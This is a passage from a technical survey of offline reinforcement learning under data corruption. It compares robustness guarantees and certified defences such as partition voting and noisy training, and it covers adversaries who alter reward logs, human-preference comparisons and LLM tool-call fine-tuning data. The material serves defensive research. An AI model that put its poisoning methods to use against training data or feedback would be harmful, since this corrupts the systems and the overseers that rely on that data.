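In Ye and colleagues' model the logged states and actions are true, so the learner can measure uncertainty exactly. The weights would not protect against an adversary who could replace whole records. In the log with ten rare records, such an adversary could turn 90 common records into invented rare ones, giving the rare direction 100 records. Each would keep its full weight, and the uncertainty would fall from 1 to 0.1. The covariance correction of Zhang and colleagues guards against this but introduces an error of order √ε.

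Keeping the states and actions true removes this source of error but does not guarantee a linear rate. In the earlier example with diluted tablets, the adversary altered only rewards and still forced a loss of order √ε, although κ stayed below 3. That example fits Ye and colleagues' model, with ζ = εn. The coverage coefficient for the tablet containing drug A shows how their theorem accommodates it:

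| Corrupted fraction ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Coverage coefficient without weights | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Coverage coefficient with weights, CC_σ | about 10 | about 100 |
| ζ/n times the unweighted coefficient | 0.026 | 0.0003 |
| ζ/n times CC_σ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

These figures are for a large log and omit constants. The records of pure drug A lose nearly all their weight, because every one of them may be false. The tablet depends on those records, so CC_σ grows as 1/√ε and the bound as √ε. With the unweighted coefficient in place of CC_σ, the bound would eventually fall far below a loss that no method can avoid, so the second form needs its stronger coverage condition.

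Ye and colleagues give an intermediate result in an appendix on distribution shift. With no shift, the result's corruption term is ζ√(CC/ξ_F)/n, where CC is the unweighted coefficient. For the tablets, ξ_F is at most ε, so this bound is also at least of order √ε.

Under full coverage, R-LSVI's rate is linear even when an adversary replaces whole records. In recent work on preference data from several agents, Nika and colleagues obtain a nearly linear rate, ε^{1−o(1)}, under arbitrary replacement and uniform coverage.

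### Both guarantees on one reward scale

A gap on Zhang and colleagues' per-step scale is H times the same gap on Ye and colleagues' scale. On the latter scale, ζ is at most εnH, so ζ/(ξn) is at most Hε/ξ. Multiplying by H gives at most H²ε/ξ on the per-step scale. The table uses this conversion for the hospital log, in which ten of the 10,000 records are false (ε = 0.001). It omits constants and sampling terms, and the largest possible gap is 5.

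| Guarantee | Coverage | Adversary may alter | Corruption term | Hospital log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-LSVI, as stated | Full | Whole records | (σ+H)H²ε/ξ | 2.75 |
| R-LSVI, errors summed over steps | Full | Whole records | (σ+H)Hε/ξ | 0.55 |
| CR-PEVI, second form | Well explored | Rewards, next states | H²ε/ξ | 0.50 |
| R-LSVI with bonus | One policy | Whole records | ((σ+H)H + H²√d)√(dκε) | 11 |
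| CR-PEVI, first form | One policy | Rewards, next states | H²ε·CC_σ | 0.16 |

The last two rows use the policy that gives drug B to severe patients. Under full coverage, the two methods have nearly the same guarantee once we sum R-LSVI's errors over the steps. The large difference between the last two rows comes partly from the weaker adversary and partly from the tabular log, where CC_σ does not grow with ζ.

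The conversion also hides a factor of H. If the adversary alters only rewards, ζ is at most εn, as in the lower bound. With ξ = 1/d, the second form then gives dHε on the per-step scale, which matches Zhang and colleagues' lower bound. A false next state can shift the target by as much as 1, because it changes the estimated value of the rest of the episode. For such corruption, the upper bound is dH²ε, which is H times the lower bound.

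### Choosing α when ζ is unknown

The theorem requires ζ for the weights and each ζ_h for the confidence radii, but a learner rarely knows these values. Ye and colleagues suggest α of order 1/√n, by analogy with online results where this choice keeps the error at the order of the clean bound if ζ is at most of order √n. For the hospital's 2,000 patients, √n is about 45, so it is unclear whether this choice would keep the error that low for a log with 300 badly wrong records.

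A related suggestion is to choose a tolerance in advance and set α as if ζ equaled it. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* proves for online learning that the guarantee then holds whenever the true corruption is below the tolerance. Above the tolerance, only the trivial bound remains, in which the loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A high tolerance protects against more attacks but weakens the guarantee on clean data. Under partial coverage, no choice of α avoids this trade-off, because the adversary in the two-armed bandit of Zhang and colleagues alters only rewards.

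In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tune α separately for each task. This is possible in a simulator, where one can run the learned policy and measure its return. A hospital with only a corrupted log would need another trustworthy way to compare policies, such as a small set of verified records.

### Later work on weighting

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* applies the same weight iteration to a method that learns transition probabilities rather than values. The method assumes known rewards, fits a transition model by weighted maximum likelihood, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among the models that fit the log well. With squared errors, the effect of corruption is easy to write as uncertainty times corruption, which the weights can then cancel. Likelihoods do not separate this way, so the proof also assumes that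 no candidate model's probabilities differ from the true ones by more than a fixed factor. The theorem again has one form with weights in the coverage coefficient and another that removes them by assuming uniform coverage. Its corruption term exceeds the paper's lower bound by a factor of H.

Most newer theory concerns online bandits, where the weighting idea began. He et al. introduced it in 2022 for linear bandits whose available actions change from round to round. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), their method achieves the optimal total loss, of order d√T + dζ over T rounds.

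In a harder online problem, one adversary chooses the rewards and another corrupts what the learner observes. Standard methods divide each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action, which also magnifies any corruption, especially for rarely chosen actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives a method for K actions with a total loss of order √(dT log K) + dζ, whose corruption term matches the lower bound up to logarithms. The method adjusts how often it samples each action, which an offline learner cannot do. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve Ye and colleagues' offline theorem for general function classes or to remove its need for ζ under partial coverage.

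## Guarantees for sparse features and for preference data

The guarantees so far assume that the log has many more records than features and that every record includes a numerical reward. Real logs can violate either assumption. For example, the hospital might add a genetic test for 10,000 mutations to the files of its 2,000 patients. R-LSVI needs a number of records that grows polynomially with the number of features d, so its guarantee would give no useful bound for this log. A log would have no numerical rewards if doctors only compared pairs of patients and noted whose treatment went better.

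### More features than patients

Tran and colleagues assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. In the linear MDP, this means that θ and μ are zero outside the same unknown set of s positions. They also scale features differently, letting each entry of φ range from −1 to 1, so a feature vector can have length √d. On this scale, ξ can equal 1 however large d is, for example when every entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

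Under full coverage, sparsity fits easily into value iteration. The algorithm is R-LSVI with a regression method that looks for sparse coefficients, and it again needs no bonus. Its suboptimality gap is of order

H³s·log(d)/(ξ√n) + H³s√ε/ξ,

where ε is the corrupted fraction of trajectories. The dimension enters only through its logarithm, which is about 9 for the 10,000 mutations. The price is √ε in place of ε. Tran and colleagues put R-LSVI's corruption term at order √d·ε/ξ, up to powers of H, so theirs is smaller only when ε exceeds s²/d. With s = 5 and d = 10,000, that threshold is 0.25%. They suspect that a better sparse regression method would reduce s√ε to √(sε).

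### Why a bonus at every pair becomes too large

Partial coverage requires a bonus, which is hard to combine with sparsity. The regression error at a state-action pair is φᵀ(ŵ − w*). Both coefficient vectors have at most s nonzero entries, so their difference has at most 2s, in some set S of positions. If S were known, the bonus could be α√(φ_SᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ_S), where φ_S keeps only the entries of φ in S, Σ̂ is the measured covariance, and α bounds the typical regression error over the logged data. Since S is unknown, the bonus has to be the largest of these values over all sets of 2s features.

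For example, suppose each mutation occurs independently in 1% of patients, so a typical patient carries about 100. Every patient in the log received drug B, whose benefit depends on five of the mutations, and the benefit of drug A is already known. The policy that always prescribes B then has κ = 1, the best possible coverage. Let α = 0.03. For any fixed set of ten mutations, only about one patient in ten carries any of them, and the average bonus is about 0.03. But every patient carries at least ten mutations, and taking the maximum over sets separately for each patient gives each one a bonus of about 0.95, enough to cancel nearly any benefit between 0 and 1. The estimate can be wrong about at most ten mutations in total, but each patient's bonus is computed as if that patient carried all ten.

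The paper's example is less convincing. Its features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the data's covariance is λ in every direction. Tran and colleagues show that the average of the maximum exceeds the maximum of the average by about s/λ, which is large when λ is small. However, the two quantities are about 2s/λ and s/λ, so they differ only by a factor of two. Rare features, like the mutations, produce a much larger ratio. In either case, the argument shows only that this bonus is too large, not that every form of pessimistic value iteration must fail.

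### Pessimism only at the start state

Value iteration chooses actions after it has fixed the values, so it must avoid overestimating the value of any state-action pair to prevent spurious correlation. In an actor-critic method, the actor holds the current policy and the critic then estimates that policy's value. Since the policy is already fixed, the critic only has to avoid overestimating the policy's total value from the start of the episode.

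The method of Tran and colleagues starts with a policy that chooses all actions equally often and repeats two steps:

1. For the current policy π, the critic finds the coefficients w_1, …, w_H that give the lowest value at the start state, subject to three constraints. Each w_h must lie within a distance α_h of the robust regression of r plus the next state's value under π. The absolute values of its entries may sum to at most H + 1 − h, and at most s entries may be nonzero.
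2. The actor adds a small multiple of w_h to its own parameters v_h. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(φᵀv_h), so actions that the critic values more become more likely.

With high probability, the coefficients of π's true values satisfy all three constraints. The critic then minimises over a set that contains them, so its estimate of π's value at the start state cannot exceed the true value. Its estimates at other states may still be too high.

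In the mutation example, the critic must use one set of coefficients for all patients. It can lower the estimated effects of ten mutations, but this changes the estimates for only about a tenth of patients. The average estimate therefore falls by at most about 0.03 instead of 0.95.

The proof compares the critic's estimate with the value of a comparison policy π̃. Their difference has two parts. The first is the advantage of π̃'s actions over the actor's, according to the critic. The actor's updates make the average of this advantage over T rounds shrink as 1/√T. The second is the critic's regression error along π̃'s path. Here κ compares the policy with the data only for vectors with at most 2s nonzero entries, so it is never larger than the ordinary κ.

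### What an efficient method costs

The size of the gap depends on the robust regression method. Tran and colleagues analyse two that work without full coverage. The first tries every set of s features with every way to discard a fraction ε of the data, and keeps the combination that fits best. With five relevant mutations among 10,000, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ feature sets, even before counting the ways to discard data. The second runs in polynomial time but has a larger error.

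| | Exhaustive regression | Efficient regression |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error from corruption | order ε | order √ε |
| Corruption term in the gap | H³√(κsε) | H³√(κs)·ε^{1/4} |
| Informative for H = κ = s = 5, ignoring constants | up to 1 false trajectory in about 16,000 | up to 1 in about 240 million |

The paper's introduction gives √(sε) for both, but the theorems give the rates in the table. Neither bound is informative for the hospital's 2,000 patients if even one file is false. The sampling error is also large and shrinks as n^{−1/4}, so halving it takes 16 times as many patients.

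The factor √s in these bounds may be unnecessary. Let Δ be the critic's coefficient error at one step. By the definition of κ, the average of |φᵀΔ| along the comparison policy's path is at most √κ times the root-mean-square of φᵀΔ over the clean data. False or deleted records affect only a fraction ε of the log, and |φᵀΔ| is at most 2H, so they can hide only a little of this error. This gives a corruption term proportional to √(κε) for the exhaustive method, without the factor √s.

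Efficient regression does not make the whole algorithm efficient, because the critic still has to find the lowest value over coefficients with at most s nonzero entries. Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for this. They warn that dropping the limit on nonzero entries could bring back a factor of √(κd). From the argument above, the increase in the bound appears smaller, since the ordinary κ would replace the sparse one. But the problem could remain hard even without the limit, because the output of a robust regression is not usually a linear function of its responses, and the constraints need not be convex.

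### Learning rewards from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to score each one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback estimates a reward function from such comparisons and then learns a policy for it. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026) study the case where an adversary inspects the comparisons and alters a fraction ε of them. The adversary can change the stated preference, the two trajectories, or both.

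They assume that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₀ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)))),

where r(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, linear in its features. Without corruption, estimating the reward is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. With corruption, Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward parameters θ and the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that fit each other best. An exact search would be hard, so their algorithm alternates. It keeps the comparisons that are most likely under the current θ, refits θ to them, and stops when the log-likelihood improves by less than ε².

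To illustrate trimming, suppose doctors make 1,000 comparisons, each between two patients whose treatment differed at one visit, where one received drug B and the other drug A. They prefer the patient on B 80% of the time, so the true reward difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. An adversary alters 50 comparisons, and the method trims 5%.

| What the adversary does | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
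|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Changes 50 preferences from B to A | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Changes 50 preferences from A to B | 1.73 | 2.14 |
| Replaces 50 pairs with patients who differ at all five visits, and records a preference for A | 0.32 | 1.39 |

In the last row, the false comparisons are almost impossible under the true reward, and trimming removes all of them. In the other rows, trimming discards the least likely comparisons, which are preferences for A. Many of these are uncorrupted, so trimming makes the estimate worse on clean data and in the third row.

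Alternating optimisation is reliable only when the features are uncorrupted. Therefore, Mandal and colleagues robustly estimate the covariance of the feature differences and rescale the data so that every direction has a variance of about 1. They then remove extreme records.

### From rewards to a policy

If the feature differences between paired trajectories cover every direction, the estimated θ is close to the true one, and a corruption-robust solver such as R-LSVI can use it directly. If both patients in every pair received the same drug at the first visit, for example, the comparisons contain no information about that drug's benefit, however often it appears in the log. R-LSVI also needs the sums of the paired trajectories' features to cover every direction.

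Under partial coverage, very different rewards can fit the comparisons almost equally well. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a confidence set of all θ whose average log-likelihood is within about 6εH√d of the trimmed estimate's, apart from sampling error. This margin is proportional to ε because one false comparison can change the log-likelihood by order H√d. They look for the policy with the best worst-case value over this set, measured relative to a reference policy because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

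To find such a policy, their algorithm searches for the least favourable reward. Let V*(θ) be the value of the best policy when the reward parameters are θ. Each policy's value is linear in θ, so V* is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The algorithm can use gradient descent to reduce V*(θ) minus the reference policy's value, calling the solver for each θ it tries. It then averages the values of θ it tried and returns the solver's policy for that average.

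The proof of the last step has a gap, because a policy that is best for the least favourable reward may not do well under the other plausible rewards. Suppose doctors compare drug A only with a placebo and find it better by 0.5, while drug B's benefit could be anything from 0 to 1. If the search starts with B's benefit at 1, it lowers that value to 0.5, where A and B tie. The average over the search is slightly above 0.5, so an exact solver returns B, whose true benefit may be 0. R-LSVI's bonus can prevent this if B is missing from the log, but the theorem is meant to hold for any accurate solver. When the solver also supplies gradients, a standard repair is to pick one of the policies from the search at random instead of solving for the average reward.

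The second difficulty is that the solver has to estimate the best value for every candidate reward, but the data are assumed to cover only the best policy for the true reward. Nika and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main challenge in extending the approach to several agents.

### Why the three rates differ

Mandal and colleagues state a rate for each of three coverage conditions. The last two columns give only the part that depends on ε.

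| Coverage | Rate | Calls to the solver | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction | ε·exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 1 | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Finite κ | ε^{1/4} | order H^{3/2}d⁵/ε³ | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Finite κ and bounded coverage ratio ν | √ε | order 1/(εν) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first rate, ε^{1−o(1)}, is close to ε for very small ε but hardly better than √ε at 1% corruption. The theorem also contains a factor of e^{2L}, where L is an upper bound on the length of a trajectory's feature vector. That length can be √H when the features of all H steps are concatenated, which makes the factor about 87 for H = 5. The factor arises because the size of a reward difference is hard to estimate from near-certain preferences. Moving a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.505 changes the implied difference by 0.02, but moving it from 0.99 to 0.995 changes it by 0.7.

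With a finite κ, the confidence set alone leads to an error of order √ε, because it limits the average squared error in the predicted preference probabilities to order ε. The ε^{1/4} error comes from how the algorithm computes gradients. R-LSVI returns a policy and an estimated value with an error f of order √ε, but no gradient, so the algorithm estimates the gradient by comparing estimated values at nearby rewards. If the rewards differ by a step μ, the value error adds an error of about f/μ to the gradient, and the step itself adds a bias of order μ. The best choice is μ = √f, which leaves an error of order √f, or ε^{1/4}.

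This procedure also requires many calls to R-LSVI. Their stated order is H^{3/2}d⁵/ε³, which is about 11 billion when H = 5, d = 4 and ε = 0.01. The theorem requires a number of comparisons of the same order.

The third result avoids the quarter power with a new solver. The gradient of V* at θ is the vector of average features that the best policy visits, so a solver that returns these averages gives the gradient directly. Mandal and colleagues build one by writing the decision problem as a linear programme and alternating gradient steps on the programme and its dual. They estimate each gradient with a robust mean, whose error of order √ε becomes the rate for the whole method.

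The new solver needs another kind of coverage, in which ν must be an upper limit on φ̄ᵀΣ⁻²φ̄, where φ̄ is the target policy's average feature vector and Σ is the data's covariance. For a tabular log, this expression is the sum of the squared ratios of the policy's shares to the data's shares. It is about 2.7 for the hospital policy that always prescribes A and about 27 for the one that gives B to severe patients. In the earlier diluted-tablet example with 1% corruption, κ is 2.6 for the tablet containing drug A, but this expression is about 103. The bound is then larger than any possible loss, which is consistent with the lower bound for that example.

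### Several agents with different preferences

Nika and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to k agents (n in their notation) whose rewards may conflict. Each comparison records which of two joint trajectories each agent prefers, and the adversary may alter a fraction ε of the comparisons. The aim is again to find a Nash equilibrium, and the Nash gap extends the two-player suboptimality gap to k agents.

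When the data cover every direction, the method estimates each agent's reward by trimmed likelihood and forms a confidence set around the estimate. For every joint policy, it computes an optimistic value for each agent's best response and a pessimistic value for the policy itself. The difference between these values, summed over agents, is an upper estimate of the Nash gap, and the method returns the joint policy with the smallest estimate. The true gap of that policy is of order kH·ε^{1−o(1)}·(1/ξ_R + 1/ξ_P), where ξ_R and ξ_P measure coverage for rewards and for transitions. The theorem also contains a factor of e^H, which is about 148 for H = 5.

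Checking every joint policy is feasible only in tiny problems. With two conditions, two drugs and five visits, one agent has 2¹⁰ deterministic policies and ten agents have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of them, not counting policies that randomise.

A second result requires the data to cover only one Nash equilibrium and the policies in which a single agent deviates from it. Its Nash gap is of order H^{5/2}kd^{3/4}√ε, multiplied by factors that grow as coverage gets worse. As with the two-player results, the coverage condition is too strong for this result to improve on the single-agent results of Mandal and colleagues.

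The method reaches √ε by replacing the gradient it needs with a simpler quantity, the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the paired trajectories. This difference is easy to estimate robustly, but it does not depend on the rewards that the method is adjusting, so every step moves in the same direction until the confidence set stops it. If one policy generated both trajectories in each pair, the difference is zero on average, even if the data cover the equilibrium well. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement is biased and argue that coverage makes it accurate enough. Coverage limits the size of the relevant feature differences but does not determine their direction, so this √ε rate is less secure than the rate under full coverage.

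A third algorithm makes the computation more manageable by seeking a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through shared random signals and no agent gains by committing in advance to a different policy. At each step of the episode, the algorithm runs a learning procedure called Optimistic Hedge for T₂ rounds to find such an equilibrium. The resulting gap has the same √ε term plus Hk²/T₂.

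Nika and colleagues call this algorithm efficient, but its running time is quasi-polynomial and contains the term (kd)^{log(1/ε)}. With natural logarithms, two agents and ten features, that term is about a million when ε = 0.01 and about 10¹² when ε = 0.0001. The robust covariance estimator that Mandal and colleagues use to rescale their data has a similar running time.

None of these three papers reports experimental results. Tran and colleagues present only theory, and Nika and colleagues leave implementation to future work. Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a large grid world in their conclusion, but the July 2026 version of their paper doesn't include the results.

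## Certificates computed for a particular dataset

Most of the bounds so far are uninformative for the hospital log unless very few records are false, partly because they must hold for every log with a given level of coverage. A certificate applies to one log and one training procedure. It guarantees that altering up to a certain number of trajectories or records cannot change the policy's action in a particular state, or cannot push its return below a particular level.

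### Voting among policies trained on separate parts

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, published the first computable certificates for offline reinforcement learning under general data poisoning. They adapted Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier defence for image classifiers. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Assign each trajectory to one of u parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that trajectory. For video games, the rule adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after division by u.
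2. Train a separate policy on each part, with any offline algorithm.
3. In each state, take the action that the most policies choose, with a fixed rule for ties.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory can change two votes, because the new one may fall into a different part. Wu and colleagues therefore count a replacement as two changes.

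Suppose 50 policies vote on a severely ill patient, 36 for drug B and 14 for drug A. Each vote that moves from B to A reduces the margin of 22 by two. After 11 changes the vote is 25 to 25, so B still wins if ties go to B, but a twelfth change could make A win. In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the certified number of changes is

⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In this example the certificate covers 11 additions and removals, or five replaced patients.

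The formula assumes that one altered trajectory gives an adversary complete control of a policy. No better formula is possible without further knowledge of the learning algorithm. Wu and colleagues prove this by constructing an algorithm for which one change beyond the certified number alters the action. The certified number also cannot exceed u/2. If the hospital's 2,000 patients are split into 50 parts, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 25 changes, or 12 replaced patients (0.6% of the log). Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each policy fewer patients to learn from.

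*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out that the argument does not require independent data, only that altering one item affects one part. So if errors entered the hospital log after collection, one could divide the log by record instead of by patient, even though a patient's five records are related.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent states, which can help when the best action rarely changes. In their example, six policies choose between two actions. The vote in the current state is tied at three each, so action 1 wins only by the tie rule and the certified number is zero. Over the last seven states, action 1 leads 36 to 6. An adversary who controls two policies can switch at most 14 of those votes, and action 1 would still lead 22 to 20, so the certified number rises to two. A variant that picks the time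 window with the largest average margin certifies only one change here, because the adversary can also influence which window it picks.

### From one state to a whole episode

A certificate for a later state is useful only if the policy still reaches that state. Suppose the environment is deterministic and every state on the policy's path has a certified number of at least five. Then five changes to the dataset cannot alter the first action, so the policy reaches the same second state. The same holds at every later step, so the return is unchanged.

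Usually some state on the path has a lower number, so Wu and colleagues search the alternative paths that start there. For a given number of changes k, the search finds every action that an adversary could cause to win in each state, follows all the resulting paths, and records the lowest return, which is the certified lower bound for k changes.

To make an action win, the adversary has to move enough votes to it from all of its rivals. Suppose three actions have 20, 20 and 10 votes, and the third loses ties. With seven changes the third action reaches 17 votes, but both rivals would have to fall to 16, which takes eight changes. With eight changes it reaches 18, and six of them are enough to bring both rivals down to 17. So the third action can win with eight changes, whereas comparing it with each rival separately would suggest six.

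The search is conservative because it lets the adversary control a different set of k policies in each state. A real adversary has to choose the altered trajectories once, so the true worst-case return may be higher than the certified one.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with episode length, so Wu and colleagues limited their return certificates to 400 steps of Freeway, a road-crossing game, and 75 steps of Breakout, a paddle-and-ball game. They could search full 30-step episodes of Highway, a driving simulator.

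The table gives their results for DQN, a standard method that estimates action values with a neural network. The certified numbers are averages over the states of an episode.

| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified changes, 30 parts | 9.9 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Certified changes, 50 parts | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Return of one policy trained on all the data | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
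| Return of the vote, 50 parts | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |

In Freeway the right action is nearly always to move forward, so the policies tend to agree. Breakout requires frequent changes of direction, and the votes are closer. Adding up votes over four steps raised the Freeway figure slightly, to 17.2, but cut the return in Breakout from 60 to 15.

The largest certified number for any state was about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout dataset.

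### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use noisy training instead of separate parts. Their method relies on differential privacy, a property of randomised procedures that limits how much any one item in a dataset can affect the result. At each update, the algorithm limits the size of the gradient, and therefore how far the data can move the network's parameters, and then adds random noise. To protect against false trajectories instead of false records, it limits the contribution of each whole trajectory. They train 50 policies this way, each with its own noise.

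Suppose two logs differ by r changes. Differential privacy guarantees that if training on one log produces some outcome with probability p, training on the other produces it with probability at most e^ρ p + δ. (They write ε for ρ.) Both ρ and δ grow with r and shrink as the noise increases. If returns lie between 0 and b, applying this guarantee to the probability of exceeding each possible return gives

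J(altered log) ≥ e^{−ρ}(J(original log) − bδ),

where J is the expected return, averaged over the training noise. For example, if δ is negligible and each altered trajectory adds 0.01 to ρ, then 70 altered trajectories can at most halve the expected return.

The same guarantee certifies individual actions. Let p₁ be the probability that a trained policy selects the leading action in some state, and p₂ the probability that it selects the runner-up. The leading action stays ahead if e^{−ρ}(p₁ − δ) is greater than e^ρ p₂ + δ. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.2 and the same privacy loss per trajectory, this holds for up to 69 altered trajectories. For their main results, Liu and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the privacy loss over many updates more tightly and so certifies actions against many more altered trajectories.

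This approach needs no search over paths, so it can certify returns in stochastic environments, over long episodes and with continuous actions. However, its guarantees hold only with high probability, and the return certificate applies to the average return over training runs, so a single trained policy can do worse.

### Certified numbers and their cost

Liu and colleagues compared their method with COPA on new datasets of 2 million records each, with 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. They used 50 parts for COPA and chose noise levels that gave both methods similar returns. The table shows the results for DQN.

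| | Freeway | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Return without a defence | 20.1 | 385.4 |
| Return, noisy training | 16.6 | 320.8 |
| Return, COPA | 16.4 | 325.7 |
| Average certified trajectories, noisy training | 58.7 | 7.6 |
| Average certified trajectories, COPA | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Largest certified number of trajectories, noisy training | 66 | 99 |
| Largest certified number of trajectories, COPA | 13 | 25 |
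| Average certified records, noisy training | 145.5 | 7.9 |

Training with noise lowers the return by about 17% in both games. Liu and colleagues describe their certified numbers as about five times larger than COPA's. The largest values fit that description, but the average for Breakout is only 15% higher than COPA's. More noise raises that average to 16.9 and lowers the return to 268. With C51, which estimates the whole distribution of returns, the same noise lowers the return from 389 to 103.

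They also report that their method keeps at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The first percentage is 70 of 976 trajectories, and the second is about 10 of the 121,892 in the original COPA experiments. The number of poisoned trajectories therefore differs by a factor of about seven, while the percentages differ by a factor of about 900 because the datasets are such different sizes.

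For a task with continuous actions, Liu and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, with a dataset of 2,000 trajectories. Training with moderate noise lowered the return from 96.5 to 87.0. They then compared the certified return with the measured return under two simple attacks on the rewards:

| Poisoned trajectories | Certified return | Measured, random rewards | Measured, reversed rewards |
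|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The measured returns are far above the certified ones, but neither attack was designed to defeat this defence. A stronger attack might bring the returns closer to the bound.

### Whether the trajectory certificates are too large

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports an error in an earlier certificate for image classifiers, which it attributes to "Liu et al." The earlier analysis did not account for several altered examples shifting an update further than one would. The reinforcement learning defence takes its central guarantee partly from a 2023 paper by the same group, so it may have the same error, although the 2026 paper does not discuss reinforcement learning.

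A rough calculation can test the certified numbers. Suppose each update uses a fraction q of the data, and the noise is σ times the largest contribution of one item. The 2026 paper notes that this is approximately equivalent to using all the data with noise of size σ/q. Under this approximation, r altered items can shift the result of T updates by (rq/σ)√T standard deviations. If all 50 policies agree on one of three actions, the method guarantees only that the action's true probability is at least about 85%. At that probability, the action remains the most likely under a shift of up to about one standard deviation.

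For false records in Freeway, r is about 145, σ is 2 and each update uses 32 of the 2 million records. The shift stays below one standard deviation for more than 700,000 updates, so the certified number is plausible. For false trajectories, r is about 59. If each update uses 32 of the 976 trajectories, the shift is close to one standard deviation after one update. Even with one trajectory per update, it reaches that level after about 1,100 updates. The trajectory figures for Freeway therefore look too large unless training was very short, and the same concern applies to HalfCheetah.

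### Newer certificates from other fields

Nobody appears to have published a newer certificate for offline reinforcement learning, but recent work on classifiers and language models could improve the existing ones. The 2026 paper on differential privacy analyzes noisy training more tightly by treating each combination of additions and removals separately. It also derives a corrected version of the earlier certificate.

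*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the individual models to improve the certificate for their vote, instead of assuming that one false label is always enough to change a model's vote. When the models are robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts can give a stronger guarantee than splitting it into very many small ones. So far, the method applies only to false labels and very wide neural networks.

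*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes bounds on the parameter values that ordinary training could reach if an adversary altered a given number of examples. The method uses neither voting nor added noise.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to language models that choose which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model on each. In the median test case, an adversary would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the call to a different valid one. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

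Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, meaning that the output cannot change, from validity, meaning that an adversary cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity may be more useful for a hospital. In the example with 20, 20 and 10 votes, one change can decide between the first two drugs, but making the third drug win takes eight changes. If only the third drug is dangerous for this patient, the close vote between the other two matters much less.

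### Stability without near-optimality

Certificates need no linear model or assumption about coverage, because they do not compare the policy with a better one. A policy that always prescribes drug A, whatever the log contains, is certified against any number of false records. Likewise, if no severely ill patient in the log received drug B, all 50 policies may agree on drug A even if B would cure these patients.

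A certificate can be informative even when the log contains false records. Suppose the action chosen by vote on the hospital's log is certified against up to 11 changes, and this log differs from the true one by at most 11 changes. Then training on the true log would have led to the same action. If the policy trained on the true log is close to optimal and none of its actions change, the policy trained on the corrupted log is equally close.

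The certificate gives no guarantee when the corruption exceeds the certified number. In the two-armed bandit from the lower bounds, an adversary falsified all 500 or so records of arm 1. If we divide that log into 50 parts, almost every part contains several of these records, so nearly all the policies choose arm 1. The vote correctly certifies this choice against up to 25 changes, but arm 1 is the wrong choice. Certificates therefore do not conflict with the lower bounds.

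Liu and colleagues criticise suboptimality bounds for measuring the distance to an optimal policy that is unattainable in practice, which makes the bounds hard to turn into a usable number. Their own return certificate gives a number, but computing it requires running the trained policies, and they used 500 episodes for each estimate. Running the policies is easy in a video game, but a hospital with only its log could not certify a return this way, although it could compute the votes for any patient.

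## Robust implicit Q-learning and what is proved about it

The bounds for linear features do not apply to neural networks, but some deep methods still tolerate corrupted data much better than others. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered states, actions, rewards or next states in benchmark logs and trained several deep methods on them. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) was more robust than the other methods to most of these corruptions, but it failed on some tasks when the next states were corrupted. Yang and colleagues then developed Robust IQL (RIQL), which makes three modifications to IQL. They also proved a theorem about IQL and a lemma about one of the modifications.

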